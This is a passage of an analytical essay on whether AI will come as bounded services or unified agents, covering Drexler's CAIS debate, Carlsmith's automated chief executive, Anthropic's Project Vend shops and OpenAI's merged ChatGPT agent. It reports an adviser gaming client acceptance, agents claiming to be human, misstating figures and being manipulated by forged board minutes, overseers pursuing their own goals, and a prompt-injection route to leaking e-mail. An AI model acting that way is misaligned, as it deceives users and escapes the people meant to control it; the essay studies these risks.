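This is more than a metaphor. Neural networks already represent pictures, sentences and products as long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and they learn to give similar things similar lists. A common measure of how well a request *q* matches a service *s* is the cosine similarity:

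similarity(*q*, *s*) = (*q* · *s*) / (|*q*| |*s*|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. The online retailer Alibaba was using this kind of matching to recommend products from a catalogue of billions, and an ordinary processor could find the 100 nearest matches among more than ten million candidates in milliseconds. Looking up the right service should therefore take little computing time.

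Existing services won't cover every request, so Drexler proposes a second layer of services that can train new ones when needed. These are slower and cost more the first time, because training needs data and computing power. A third, still slower layer would research new methods of building AI. In Drexler's view, the breadth of any one model matters much less than people assume, because the collection of services can grow to cover whatever customers want.

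But matching one request to one service is the easy case. Most jobs worth automating need many services in the right order, each getting what it needs from the others. The difficulty in the Lisbon trip was telling the fare-search program that the client's office closes at four, not finding the program.

### What Drexler concedes

Drexler describes agents as one class of product that AI services would supply. Because he envisions these services as comprehensive, they would include building dangerous agents for anyone who asked. He thinks people will probably build AGI unless others actively prevent it, because so many dream of doing so. But he denies that buyers will need such agents to compete.

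He also gives an example of how easily the methods that produce services might be misused. Someone could let a system that learns by trial and error use the internet, including other AI services, and reward it for moving money into certain accounts. It could learn to bet that a share price will fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid.

Drexler hopes that highly capable services will arrive first, so that people can use them for advice and security before they have to deal with a dangerous agent. Wei Dai, who had read the report in draft, doubted there would be any such interval. He asked why someone couldn't connect a service that makes plans to one that carries them out, and give the pair access to the internet.

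Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read summary of the report, partly defended Drexler. He argued that the training methods of the time produced systems that optimised over short periods, and that it was unclear how to make one that planned far ahead. He also thought a planner joined to an executor was different from a single agent with a fixed goal of its own, because people could read the plan before it was carried out. But he agreed that the plan might call for deceiving people or seizing resources. His defence therefore depends on somebody reading the plan, and the person Dai had in mind would have removed that step to save time.

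Dai's argument matters for the economics as well as safety. If Dai is right, merging control takes little more than some connecting software, and a market full of good services would make merging easier.

### Tasks that don't divide

The economist Robin Hanson collected several early criticisms of Drexler in a blog post, *How Lumpy AI Services?*. The most detailed came from Richard Ngo, who discussed the ideas with Drexler before publishing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

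One objection is that many tasks don't split neatly. Ngo's example was the piece he was writing, which required him to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. He had formed it from conversations and reading, and it kept changing as he wrote. If one service understood the ideas and another wrote the essay, the first would have to pass on an impression it was still forming.

Ngo objected to parts whose jobs people have specified, or can at least understand, not to internal parts in general. He argued that people aren't clever enough to find the best way of dividing up thought, so a system that learns its own divisions will outcompete one that people have divided up. If any part that does some useful computation counts as a service, then each lobe of the human brain is a service, and we learn nothing about a system's safety by calling its parts services.

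Drexler has a partial answer in his account of engineering design. He divides the work into talking with the client, translating the client's wishes into technical specifications, repeatedly generating and testing designs, and storing useful results in a library. Human engineers already organise the work in much this way. He argues that a general agent would have to perform the same functions, and that combining them in one opaque system would only hide them. His account also allows components to work closely together and to exchange information in forms that people can't read.

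That last allowance answers Ngo's point about performance but gives up some of the safety benefit, a criticism Shah made directly. The more closely services work together, the harder it becomes to tell what information each one has or to notice when one misbehaves.

I think Ngo's essay example shows only that some services have to be large, which is less than he wanted. Writing an essay is a limited task, so one system could do all of it and stop, and that system would be a service by Drexler's definition. To show that the market needs agents with open-ended goals, Ngo would need a task that can't be finished, or one whose parts stretch over years and can't wait for a person.

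Peter McCluskey, another critic Hanson quotes, came closer with the example of curing cancer. Under Drexler's approach, people and AI would divide the research into narrower goals, and people would check that each was acceptable. McCluskey guessed that this might delay a cure by hours to months compared with using a single agent. He had no example where he expected the delay to create a strong incentive to use the agent, but he found this one "close enough to be unsettling".

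Drexler replies that in medicine, human checking is part of the job. Laws and ethical rules require people to approve experiments on living subjects, and patients and doctors need to make their own decisions, so nobody could use the results of an agent that skipped these steps. This argument is strong where the same rules bind every competitor, but weaker for the laboratory stages before any patient is involved, where a rival who checks less may get results sooner.

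### Shared faculties and quick learning

Ngo also argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for everything they do. If many services need the same faculties, it should be more efficient to build them once and unify the services into one system. If that system could pick up a new task as quickly as a person does, nobody would have to keep training new services, and he thought the system would no longer be a service in any useful sense.

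Drexler would share capabilities by letting many services call the same component. Training a component for one purpose then improves it for every similar purpose, so a firm gets much of the saving without building a single agent. Quick learning is harder for him to accommodate. He assigns it to the slower layers of his map, where a request for an unfamiliar task triggers the training of a new service.

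Language models have since made Ngo's argument the stronger one in this exchange. A user can describe a new task in a sentence, perhaps with two or three examples, and the same model that handles nearly every other task will often do it at once, without further training.

But one model with shared abilities need not be one agent, since a company can still sell it as many separate services. The model usually stays the same from one job to the next, as Drexler's separation of learning from doing would suggest. So Ngo was right that abilities would merge into one model, but wrong, or at least premature, in thinking that the result could no longer be a service.

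Another of Ngo's arguments has held up less well. He noted that humans are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that they got it by interacting fairly freely with the world while pursuing open-ended goals. Many researchers expected to reach AGI in a similar way, by training agents in simulated worlds. Instead, the first systems with very broad abilities got most of them from predicting text. Barak makes the same point against Gwern with his forklift analogy.

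### End-to-end training

Shah agreed with Drexler that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing power, but he expected a single AGI agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build one. His main argument came from the recent history of machine learning. Engineers used to build translation programs from separate parts, such as one that matched words between languages and another that put them in order. This worked less well than training a single neural network to go from the original sentence to the translation (end-to-end training). Shah saw the same change in computer vision and expected it in robotics.

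In reply, Drexler asked what end-to-end training would mean for a system that does everything. A translation network has a clear input, output and measure of success, but it is hard to say what the input and measure of success would be for a system that drives, makes witty conversation and does AI research. Because these are many different ends, he expected developers to train many different systems. He told Shah that connections between subjects such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek are sparse because of the subjects themselves, and would still be sparse for a much larger mind. Shah suspected that the sparseness has more to do with the limits of human minds, but admitted that he didn't know how to argue for this.

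Drexler's question about the measure of success turned out to have an answer, at least for tasks people write about, because developers could train a model to predict the next word. Doing that well on a large enough collection of text requires some grasp of translation, programming, conversation, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek, so a single measure covers them all. Drexler's question was reasonable, but he took the lack of an obvious answer as evidence that there wasn't one.

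A couple of years after the report, Shah restated his view in a form that is easier to test. He said that for any task, an end-to-end system with enough data, computing power and model size will beat a structured one on the kind of cases it trained on, and that harder tasks need more of these. Structured systems should therefore handle the most complex jobs that anyone can automate at a given moment. As models grow, single systems take over those jobs, and people build new structured systems for jobs that were previously out of reach.

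If he is right, services might never lose for good, because they would keep moving to harder work. Experiments that compare one agent with a team would also go out of date quickly, because the results would depend on how strong the model was at the time. Shah added that structured systems should perform better on cases unlike their training data, and buyers who care about rare disasters might pay for that.

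### What Drexler got wrong, and what he now says

In 2019 Drexler wrote that for AI systems generality was "a challenge, not a default". He found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise over the full range of human knowledge. He also predicted that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. Within a few years one language model could translate, write code, hold a conversation and suggest a decent route between two cities.

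His cost argument failed to predict this because it treated each task separately. Suppose a general model costs $100 million to train and can do 1,000 different tasks, which comes to $100,000 a task. A specialised model for one of those tasks costs $300,000 to build, but it answers a request for 0.2 cents where the general model needs 1 cent. The specialist saves 0.8 cents a request and costs $200,000 more to create, so it pays for itself only after

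$200,000 / $0.008 = 25 million requests

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Drexler was right that unused abilities waste computation every time a system runs. For most tasks, though, that waste costs less than building a separate system, so specialised systems make sense mainly for jobs that companies do in enormous volume.

Other parts of the report look better. Drexler expected neural networks to use ordinary software tools much as people do, and language models now call search engines, calculators and databases. His claim that broad knowledge is compatible with a limited task has held up too, since a chatbot may know enough chemistry to discuss explosives but be used only to correct invoices.

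In his 2023 update, Drexler acknowledged that he hadn't expected one general technology to supply so many services. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, because developers can adapt a general model to a role through extra training or just instructions. He also accepted that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that a general agent must be more complicated to build than a set of services. Language models were also evidence that general agents might be easier to develop than he had thought, which makes it less likely that services will come well before them, as he had hoped.

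Drexler didn't change his mind about demand. He said he knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused systems, and he attributed the continued ambition to build one to inertia, a habit of imagining AI as a person, and bragging rights. This seems too dismissive. The customer in Gwern's example, who wants a trip booked, has an ordinary reason to prefer something that looks like one agent.

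But Drexler's own forecast allowed for that customer. He expected the most versatile services to interpret what people want and coordinate other models, until they did the work of a well-behaved general agent. The difference would be that people could inspect and replace the parts behind the interface. If so, the two sides may be predicting products that look identical to the buyer. The products would differ in whether their parts really have limits and whether a person can still intervene between them, and buyers may not care much about either.

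### How lumpy will services be?

Hanson thought the two sides were arguing about how large AI services will be. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he calls a service lumpy if it covers a wide set of tasks that would be much less efficient to split up. He observes that everyone in the debate agrees it is easier to see and control what passes between services than what happens inside one, but the critics expect efficiency to produce some very lumpy services.

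Hanson suspects that people who imagine one vast, unstructured AI are making a mistake similar to that of Marx and Engels, who predicted that capitalism would merge each industry into one monopoly and then merge the monopolies into a few giants. Large firms did appear, but most scholars no longer expect unregulated firms to become huge. Small firms tend to be more efficient unless there is a particular reason to be big. Hanson also suspects that beginners underestimate how hard it is to build large software systems without internal structure.

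The comparison is useful, but it may not fully apply to AI. Firms are limited partly by how much their managers can attend to, and managers can't copy themselves, whereas developers can run as many copies of an AI system as their computers allow. Hanson's evidence is also about firms, and a firm can own many separate services. Even if AI companies stayed small, each might sell a unified agent.

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist at all if markets are so good at organising production. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, learn the price, negotiate, and write a contract that covers things neither of them can foresee. An employer avoids many of these transaction costs by hiring somebody and telling them what to do as the need arises. But managers make more mistakes as they direct more activities. A firm therefore grows until organising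 one more transaction inside it costs as much as buying the same thing outside.

Hand-offs between AI services have transaction costs too. Someone has to describe the job, pass on the background, check the result and decide who is to blame when it goes wrong. An agent should therefore use an outside specialist if

saving from the specialist > extra cost of finding, instructing and checking it

An agent preparing a contract could review the legal terms itself or pay a specialised legal service. AI could change the case for each option.

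| Situation | Saving from the specialist | Extra cost of using it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, manual purchasing | $3.00 | $3.50 | Do it in-house |
| AI makes finding and checking sellers cheap | $3.00 | $1.00 | Buy the service |
| The general agent also becomes nearly as good at law | $0.50 | $1.00 | Do it in-house |

Lower transaction costs by themselves favour separate services, because a specialist is then worth hiring for a smaller advantage. But the AI progress that lowers those costs can also shrink the specialist's advantage or make it easier to coordinate work inside one system, and either change favours merging. Theory alone doesn't show which effect is larger, and the answer could easily differ between law and translation.

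Hanson also lists reasons firms grow large that are unrelated to efficient production. Firms pool patents, governments tax and regulate sales between firms but not transfers within them, and complying with regulation has fixed costs that a large company can spread more widely. If AI services merge for reasons like these, the merger won't be evidence that unified agents work better. Hanson would rather remove such incentives than assume that giant firms are inevitable.

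Even where buying services is cheap, someone has to decide which ones to buy. The Lisbon agent might use a fare service from one company and a visa service from another, both bounded in Drexler's sense, and still choose every step itself. A good market in services would then make the unified agent more useful, so Drexler's services could become parts of the agents Gwern describes.

Ngo expected the difficulty to concentrate in this deciding component, which he called an overseer, because its job is so broad. It would need a wide understanding of the world to combine services for unfamiliar tasks, and it would have to keep working for as long as a complex plan lasted. He accepted that developers can keep many services limited and focused on the short term, but doubted they could do the same for the one that allocates all the others. He guessed Drexler would reply that developers could build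 the overseer from bounded services too. That leaves open whether such an overseer could compete with one built without that restriction.

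## An automated chief executive built from specialised services

An overseer made of bounded services might look like the automated chief executive that Carlsmith describes, in an example he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. In it, one system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will earn a lot. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into sub-tasks for other systems.

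Together, the four parts choose actions by their expected effect on earnings and then take them, so the combined system is an agentic planner in Carlsmith's sense. Its designers would have connected the parts for this purpose. No single part has the goal of raising earnings by legal and ethical means. The first only forecasts, and the third only predicts a panel's verdict. Even the system that writes the plans isn't an agentic planner, because it doesn't carry them out.

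Drexler worried that connected services might develop risky agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He wanted researchers to study groups of services both as engineering designs and as possible agents. He thought people who deliberately build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, would be an especially hard problem.

### One decision

Suppose a furniture maker is losing sales in its shops. The second system generates 1,000 plans, and the company runs the best one that passes the ethics check:

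choose the plan *p* with the highest *E*(*p*), among plans where *A*(*p*) ≥ *t*

Here *E* is the predicted earnings over five years, *A* is the predicted chance that the panel would approve, and *t* is a threshold that somebody at the company has set. Four of the plans, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Plan | Predicted earnings | Predicted chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tell owners of older sofas, falsely, that spare parts no longer exist | $63 million | 22% |
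| Buy a rival and close its factory | $55 million | 91% |
| Close the shops and sell online | $48 million | 97% |
| Keep the shops and raise prices | $41 million | 99% |

If *t* is 90 per cent, the company buys the rival. The fourth system then orders a valuation, applies for a loan, drafts a letter to the rival's owners and prepares redundancy notices. If *t* is 95 per cent, the company closes its own shops instead. The threshold therefore determines which group of workers lose their jobs, though whoever set it may have thought of it as a technical detail.

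The ethics check is also weaker than it looks, because the plan generator searches for plans that pass it. Suppose a real panel would reject 200 of the 1,000 plans, and the third system wrongly passes 5 per cent of those. That leaves 10 bad plans among about 810 that pass, so a plan picked at random would be bad only 1.2 per cent of the time. But the company picks the plan with the highest predicted earnings. If cheating raises predicted earnings, the 10 bad plans will rank near the top, and the chance of choosing one could be far higher.

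### Where a person can stand

Drexler distinguishes three ways for people to be involved in automated research. They can participate in the process, which may delay it. They can also guide it by setting goals and judging results, or monitor it and step in when something looks wrong. He argues that guidance and monitoring need not slow basic AI research, but that applications with direct effects on the world raise different problems.

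The furniture maker could use all three. A person could guide the system by choosing the five-year goal and the threshold. A real panel could replace the third system, or an executive could choose among the plans that pass. Someone could approve each sub-task, and someone else could watch the results and stop the purchase.

If companies keep approval mainly for rare and expensive decisions, as the approval rule suggests, they will drop the checks on sub-tasks first. Those checks give poor protection. An employee could approve the valuation, the loan application and the letter to the rival's owners without finding anything wrong, and never learn that the plan ends with a closed factory. It would be much better to have a person approve the choice of plan. Carlsmith thinks that having people do some of the sub-tasks could be a useful check on the whole system, but he expects pressure to automate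 those too, as people increasingly limit what the system can do.

### Would the company keep its chief executive?

Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out, there is no reason to keep the chief executive. The narrow systems would then consolidate into one system that decides and acts, possibly with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. This would merge control and could happen without merging any models. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

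Even if a company no longer needs a human chief executive, it may have little reason to remove one. A chief executive's salary is small next to a large company's earnings, so the main drawback of keeping one is delay, and Drexler argues that delay rarely matters in strategy. Machines may take over tactical decisions such as guiding missiles, but strategic plans guide actions over months or years. Governments have revised American nuclear strategy over decades, although the strategy itself allows for an immediate counterstrike. In the same way, the furniture maker's board could decide in March to let software immediately match any rival's price cut of up to 10 per cent.

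Drexler also points out that a system able to make excellent decisions can suggest excellent options, so an executive short of time could scan a list of them and make a "quick, gut choice". He expects few events to require a faster change of strategy, and says that approved strategies can leave room for those that do. Delegating increasingly high-level decisions would therefore bring growing risks and shrinking benefits, so he expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone forces them out, perhaps because they have lost the trust of more powerful people.

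That exception is a large one for chief executives, because a board can dismiss them. If a rival company without a chief executive earned noticeably more, investors would ask why they were paying for theirs, and the executive's wish to stay would count for little. Drexler's argument works better for the board and the owners, who have their own reasons to keep authority and fewer people above them who could take it away.

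The executive also has to revise its plans after making a decision. Buying the rival might take two years, and if a lender withdraws in the seventh month, some component has to detect this and change the plan. Ngo's overseer does this job, and he warned that an overseer with its own goals could use all the other services to pursue them.

The company could avoid a permanent overseer by running the four systems again each month and giving them a record of what has happened. Each run would be a bounded service that finishes in an hour. But the series of runs would still pursue five-year earnings, because the first system predicts those and the record would carry the plan from one month to the next. Short runs therefore don't prevent the combined system from pursuing a long-term goal, but they do give people a regular chance to read the record and change the goal.

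Carlsmith thinks AI systems with short-term goals would have less reason to gather power, since much of the benefit of power comes later. He doubts that buyers will settle for such systems, because people have long-term aims and will want to automate long jobs such as running factories and companies. Smaller systems could do parts of these jobs with people in between, but he expects competition to push those people out here too.

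### Choosing from a menu

Drexler's menu keeps a person in charge only if that person's choice is meaningful. Suppose the software narrows 1,000 plans to five and the executive picks one. The software has cut the field by a factor of 200 (about 7.6 halvings) and the executive by a factor of five (about 2.3). If the executive can't tell which plans are good, even that final choice is guesswork.

This guesswork may cost little. If the five plans would earn $50 million, $49 million, $48 million, $47 million and $46 million, a random choice would earn an average of $2 million less than the best one. A company can easily afford that, so competition would put little pressure on it to remove the executive. But keeping the executive costs little only because the choice hardly affects the result. An executive who spent six weeks investigating the plans would have more control but cause more delay.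 Drexler's argument requires an executive who is as fast as the one who guesses and has the judgement of the one who investigates.

The menu's author could also steer the choice. Drexler considers an adviser that developers have trained to produce results. Its score depends on

chance that the client accepts × value of the plan if accepted

Suppose one plan is worth $50 million and the client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it, while another is worth $40 million and has a 90 per cent chance. The adviser scores $25 million for recommending the first and $36 million for the second, so it recommends the worse plan. It could raise its score to $40 million by playing down the first plan's risks until the client had an 80 per cent chance of accepting it. Drexler's solution is to train the adviser only on the value of a plan if the client accepts it. The chance of acceptance then no longer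 affects the score, which removes the reward for manipulating the client.

This solves part of the problem. An honest adviser can still be wrong, and the client may be unable to tell. Developers also see real results only for the plans that companies adopt, so they have to estimate the value of the rest. Drexler himself warns that competition may favour advisers with appealing messages, because clients choose which adviser to buy.

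The best case for the menu is that people can choose between consequences they care about even when they can't predict them. The furniture maker's owner may not know how a takeover would affect earnings, but she knows she doesn't want to close a factory. Drexler suggests that the software offer options that differ in costs, benefits and risks, without reducing these to a single score. If the descriptions are accurate, the owner has real control.

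Carlsmith's four systems wouldn't generate that menu. The plan generator looks for high earnings, so it would probably never produce a plan for keeping every shop and accepting a smaller profit. The owner would need a generator that looks for different trade-offs, the right to reject the whole list, and preferably a critic that doesn't share the generator's mistakes.

### Project Vend: a shopkeeper and its manager

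AI systems have already run a few very small businesses. In the best-documented trial, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's partner, Andon Labs, tests AI systems for safety and had built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending business. The two companies wanted to see how such a business would do with real customers.

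The first shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without the agent's knowledge, also played the wholesaler. *Project Vend*, a post on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, quotes the agent's instructions, which told it to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

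Claudius lost money. Its steepest loss came when it bought a lot of tungsten cubes, which employees had started ordering as a joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Employees talked it into discounts, which it resumed days after announcing it would stop. It also claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but thought better tools and models could fix many of the failures.

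In the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and divided the work. Claudius got a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Seymour Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Another agent, Clothius, designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise. Claudius could now check what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

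The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The sums were small. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80.

Anthropic doubts that Cash, the manager, helped. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It approved roughly 89 per cent of requests for lenient treatment of customers and refused more than 100. Some nights Cash and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic attributes these problems to both agents running on the same underlying model and sharing its blind spots. Clothius worked better, probably because its job was clearly separate. A simple procedure that made Claudius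 check prices and delivery times before answering a customer also worked better.

This is evidence for Drexler's argument for dividing up work, but it also shows a risk in the checkers he proposes. A reviewer built from the same model as the system it reviews may approve the same mistakes. When an engineer proposed fixing the price of a large onion purchase months ahead, Claudius and Cash both agreed, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

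The trial can't show how much the division of labour contributed, because Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions. By then, the customers, who were employees, had grown tired of pressing for discounts.

The agents were also bad at knowing who was in charge. During a vote to choose the manager agent's name, an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had backed a suggestion from a colleague called Mihir. Claudius believed this and announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, so the people running the project had to take control back and give it to Cash. Anthropic later let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, and one of them gave Claudius forged board minutes suspending Cash's power to approve decisions. According to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), the newsroom quickly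 manipulated the agent. A board that wants to control an automated executive therefore needs a secure way to give it orders, as well as the legal right to do so.

### The shops and cafés of 2026

Andon Labs has since tried larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let an agent called Luna design the store, advertise jobs and interview applicants by phone, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. One of its mistakes is in the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Pena (2026), in *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, quotes a claim that Luna is already making a profit. That would be less impressive if the figure left out the rent, the wages or the time of the engineers who built the system.

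An agent called Mona runs a café in Stockholm for the same company. In its first week of ordering, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until staff pointed out that they would probably explode, according to an account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). To avoid fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Like the trip to Lisbon, this was a failure to pass on information, because what the staff knew about the kitchen hadn't reached the component placing the orders.

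These businesses are the closest thing so far to Carlsmith's executive. Fortune (2026) describes a lead agent that acts as a "mechanical CEO" over sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, with no human decision-makers. People do the physical work, and Andon Labs has built in protections for them. The shops show that a company can put software in charge of a small business, but Andon Labs can keep the experiment going even if they don't beat their competitors, so they are little evidence of whether such businesses would succeed in the market.

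### What company law requires

The law in many places still requires a human on a company's board. Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs many of the largest American companies, puts a company's business under the direction of its board and requires every director to be a human being. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only one human director, but it also requires directors to exercise independent judgement.

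These rules protect the board but do little to protect the jobs below it. Directors can delegate most of the running of a company, and neither rule requires a person to do the work of Carlsmith's four systems. The AI would then have roughly the same position as today's chief executives, with people above it who set the goal, approve the largest decisions and can stop it.

Delaware's courts have sometimes demanded real attention from those people. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court found Trans Union's directors grossly negligent for approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute oral presentation. Choosing from a menu by gut feeling could also count as gross negligence. But in 1986 Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for this kind of carelessness, and many did.

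So the law probably does most to slow the removal of people in large companies, where shareholders have the money and the motive to ask how the board reached a decision. A small private company needs only one human director in either jurisdiction. One person could be the director of 100 AI-run companies and give each a few minutes a week.

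## OpenAI's merged ChatGPT agent and the cost of smaller specialised models

OpenAI's choices are better evidence of what customers will pay for than those of Andon Labs, because OpenAI has to sell its products while Andon Labs can keep a shop open at a loss. In early 2025 OpenAI offered two agents. Operator used a web browser by looking at the screen, scrolling, clicking and typing, and deep research read many web pages and wrote a report. In July 2025 OpenAI combined them into ChatGPT agent.

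### Why OpenAI joined them

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) explains that Operator couldn't analyse a subject in depth or write a detailed report, while deep research couldn't use a website's controls to refine its results or reach pages behind a login. Customers also sent Operator many requests that were better suited to deep research. Drexler would have solved this with software that finds the right service for each request, but OpenAI put both abilities into one service.

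The merged agent also avoids some hand-offs. It works on its own virtual computer, with two kinds of browser, a command line for running code, and connections to programs such as Gmail. It can download a file, change it with a command and look at the result in the browser, and the computer keeps the context throughout. In *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, the team described tasks lasting up to an hour. An agent like this could read that the client in Lisbon closes at four and still have that fact when it searched for flights.

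OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes one new model, from the same family as the reasoning model o3, that combines the strengths of both products and chooses which tool to use at each step. So OpenAI merged the two products' abilities and the control of the work, as well as their interface.

### Did the merged agent do better?

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, ChatGPT agent scored 68.9 per cent, 17.4 points more than deep research. On WebArena, a test of completing tasks on websites, it beat the model behind Operator. OpenAI also reported that it did much better than deep research on the financial modelling that junior investment bankers do.

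ChatGPT agent also beat a specialised product from another company, Microsoft's Copilot in Excel, on SpreadsheetBench, which tests whether a system can edit realistic spreadsheets. The agent scored 45.5 per cent when it could edit the files directly, against 20.0 per cent for Copilot and 71.3 per cent for people. The Copilot score came from Excel on Windows, while OpenAI tested its agent with different software on a Mac. OpenAI's set-up probably didn't help the agent, because an older model, GPT-4o, scored 16.8 per cent in it and 18.4 per cent in the Windows one.

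All these results come from OpenAI, which also created BrowseComp. They can't show how much of the improvement came from merging, because the new agent had a newer model and more tools than the products it replaced. A fair test would have compared the merged agent with two separate services using the same new model, but OpenAI published no such comparison.

OpenAI closed Operator after a few weeks but kept the original deep research as an option inside ChatGPT. The company said the older feature might take longer but gave more detailed answers by default. Some customers evidently still wanted the specialised service after OpenAI released its replacement.

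### What the user still had to approve

ChatGPT agent combined many abilities but had limited autonomy. OpenAI trained it to ask permission before any action with real-world consequences, such as a purchase. For some critical tasks, including sending e-mail, the user had to watch the agent work. It refused high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Users could connect their e-mail and calendar for the agent to read, but they had to log in themselves before it could act on those sites.

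These rules fit the idea that companies keep approval where mistakes could do serious harm. Confirming a purchase takes seconds and can prevent a large loss. Watching the agent write an e-mail is much less attractive, because the user saves little time. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting the required oversight to make the agent more useful, which is the pressure Gwern predicted, but that the agent had to remain safe.

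The confirmation rule can fail because it depends on OpenAI's training: the agent asks the user only if it recognises that the action is important. The furniture maker's ethics check also depended on a fallible system.

Merging also created a new danger. A web page can contain hidden instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Because ChatGPT agent could read both web pages and the user's e-mail, such instructions might get it to send private e-mail to the attacker. A service that could read only one of them would either have no e-mail to leak or never see the attacker's page. OpenAI monitored for such attacks but acknowledged that the wider tools and larger audience made the agent riskier overall than Operator. The company advised users to switch off connections they didn't need for a task, which makes the agent more like a bounded service.

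### From ChatGPT agent to ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's next big launch, GPT-5 in August 2025, merged the interface but kept the models separate. GPT-5 appeared in ChatGPT as one system, but a component called a router chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasoned for longer, based on the difficulty of the request and what the user asked for.

The router broke for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. It was an early sign of a problem with routing, because customers judge the whole product by the answers of whichever model the router picks.

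Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, instead moved from a specialised model to general ones. When it launched in May 2025, it used a version of o3 trained specially for software engineering. By July 2026, OpenAI was offering the same general GPT-5.6 models in Codex, in a separate product called ChatGPT Work, and to outside developers. Users on paid plans could choose between two of the smaller models, Terra and Luna.

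OpenAI's newest models follow the same pattern. GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, is available in ChatGPT Work and Codex but not yet in ordinary chats, according to Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI has marked its announcement of ChatGPT agent as outdated and directs readers to newer products.

| Product | Interface | Model | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | One | One new model | The agent chose its steps, and the user confirmed important actions |
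| GPT-5 in ChatGPT, August 2025 | One | Two, a fast one and a reasoning one | A router chose the model for each request |
| Codex and ChatGPT Work, 2026 | Separate | The same general models in both | The user chooses the product and, on some plans, the model |

OpenAI's models became more general and it used them in more products, but it kept selling separate products for different kinds of work instead of moving steadily towards a single agent for everything. This is roughly what one would expect if building one general model costs less than building many specialised ones, but customers still like products designed for their job.

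### The case for small models

An agent that arranges a trip makes many small requests to a language model, such as filling in a form or turning a search into a command that a booking system can read. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that sending all of these requests to a large general model wastes money. They propose using small models by default, each adapted to its task, and calling a large one only when necessary.

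Belcak and his colleagues work for NVIDIA. They present the paper's views as their own, but several of the small models and programs they use as evidence are NVIDIA's. The company also sells the chips that run large models, so it has a commercial interest in both.

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device quickly enough to serve one person. In 2025 that meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. The paper reports that running a model with 7 billion parameters takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than running one with 70 to 175 billion. Adapting a small model to a new task takes only a few hours on a graphics chip, and an agent's own past requests can supply the 10,000 to 100,000 examples needed.

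This fixes the weakest part of Drexler's cost argument, which assumed that each specialist would be built from scratch. If a company could adapt an existing small model for $5,000, the hypothetical specialist would recover its cost after 625,000 requests instead of 25 million.

Belcak and colleagues then estimated how much of the work small models could take over in three existing agents:

- **MetaGPT**, which imitates a software company with separate roles, could send about 60 per cent of its requests to small models. Routine code would move, while decisions about a program's overall design would stay with a large model.
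- **Open Operator**, which automates office workflows, could send about 40 per cent, because many of its requests require several steps of reasoning or a memory of the conversation.
- **Cradle**, which operates ordinary computer programs from pictures of the screen, could send about 70 per cent. It would still need a large model when something unexpected appeared on the screen.

They did not replace any of these requests and measure what happened, so the percentages are informed guesses. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) makes the same recommendation, but it surveys other people's results up to late 2025, so it adds no direct test of the cost claims.

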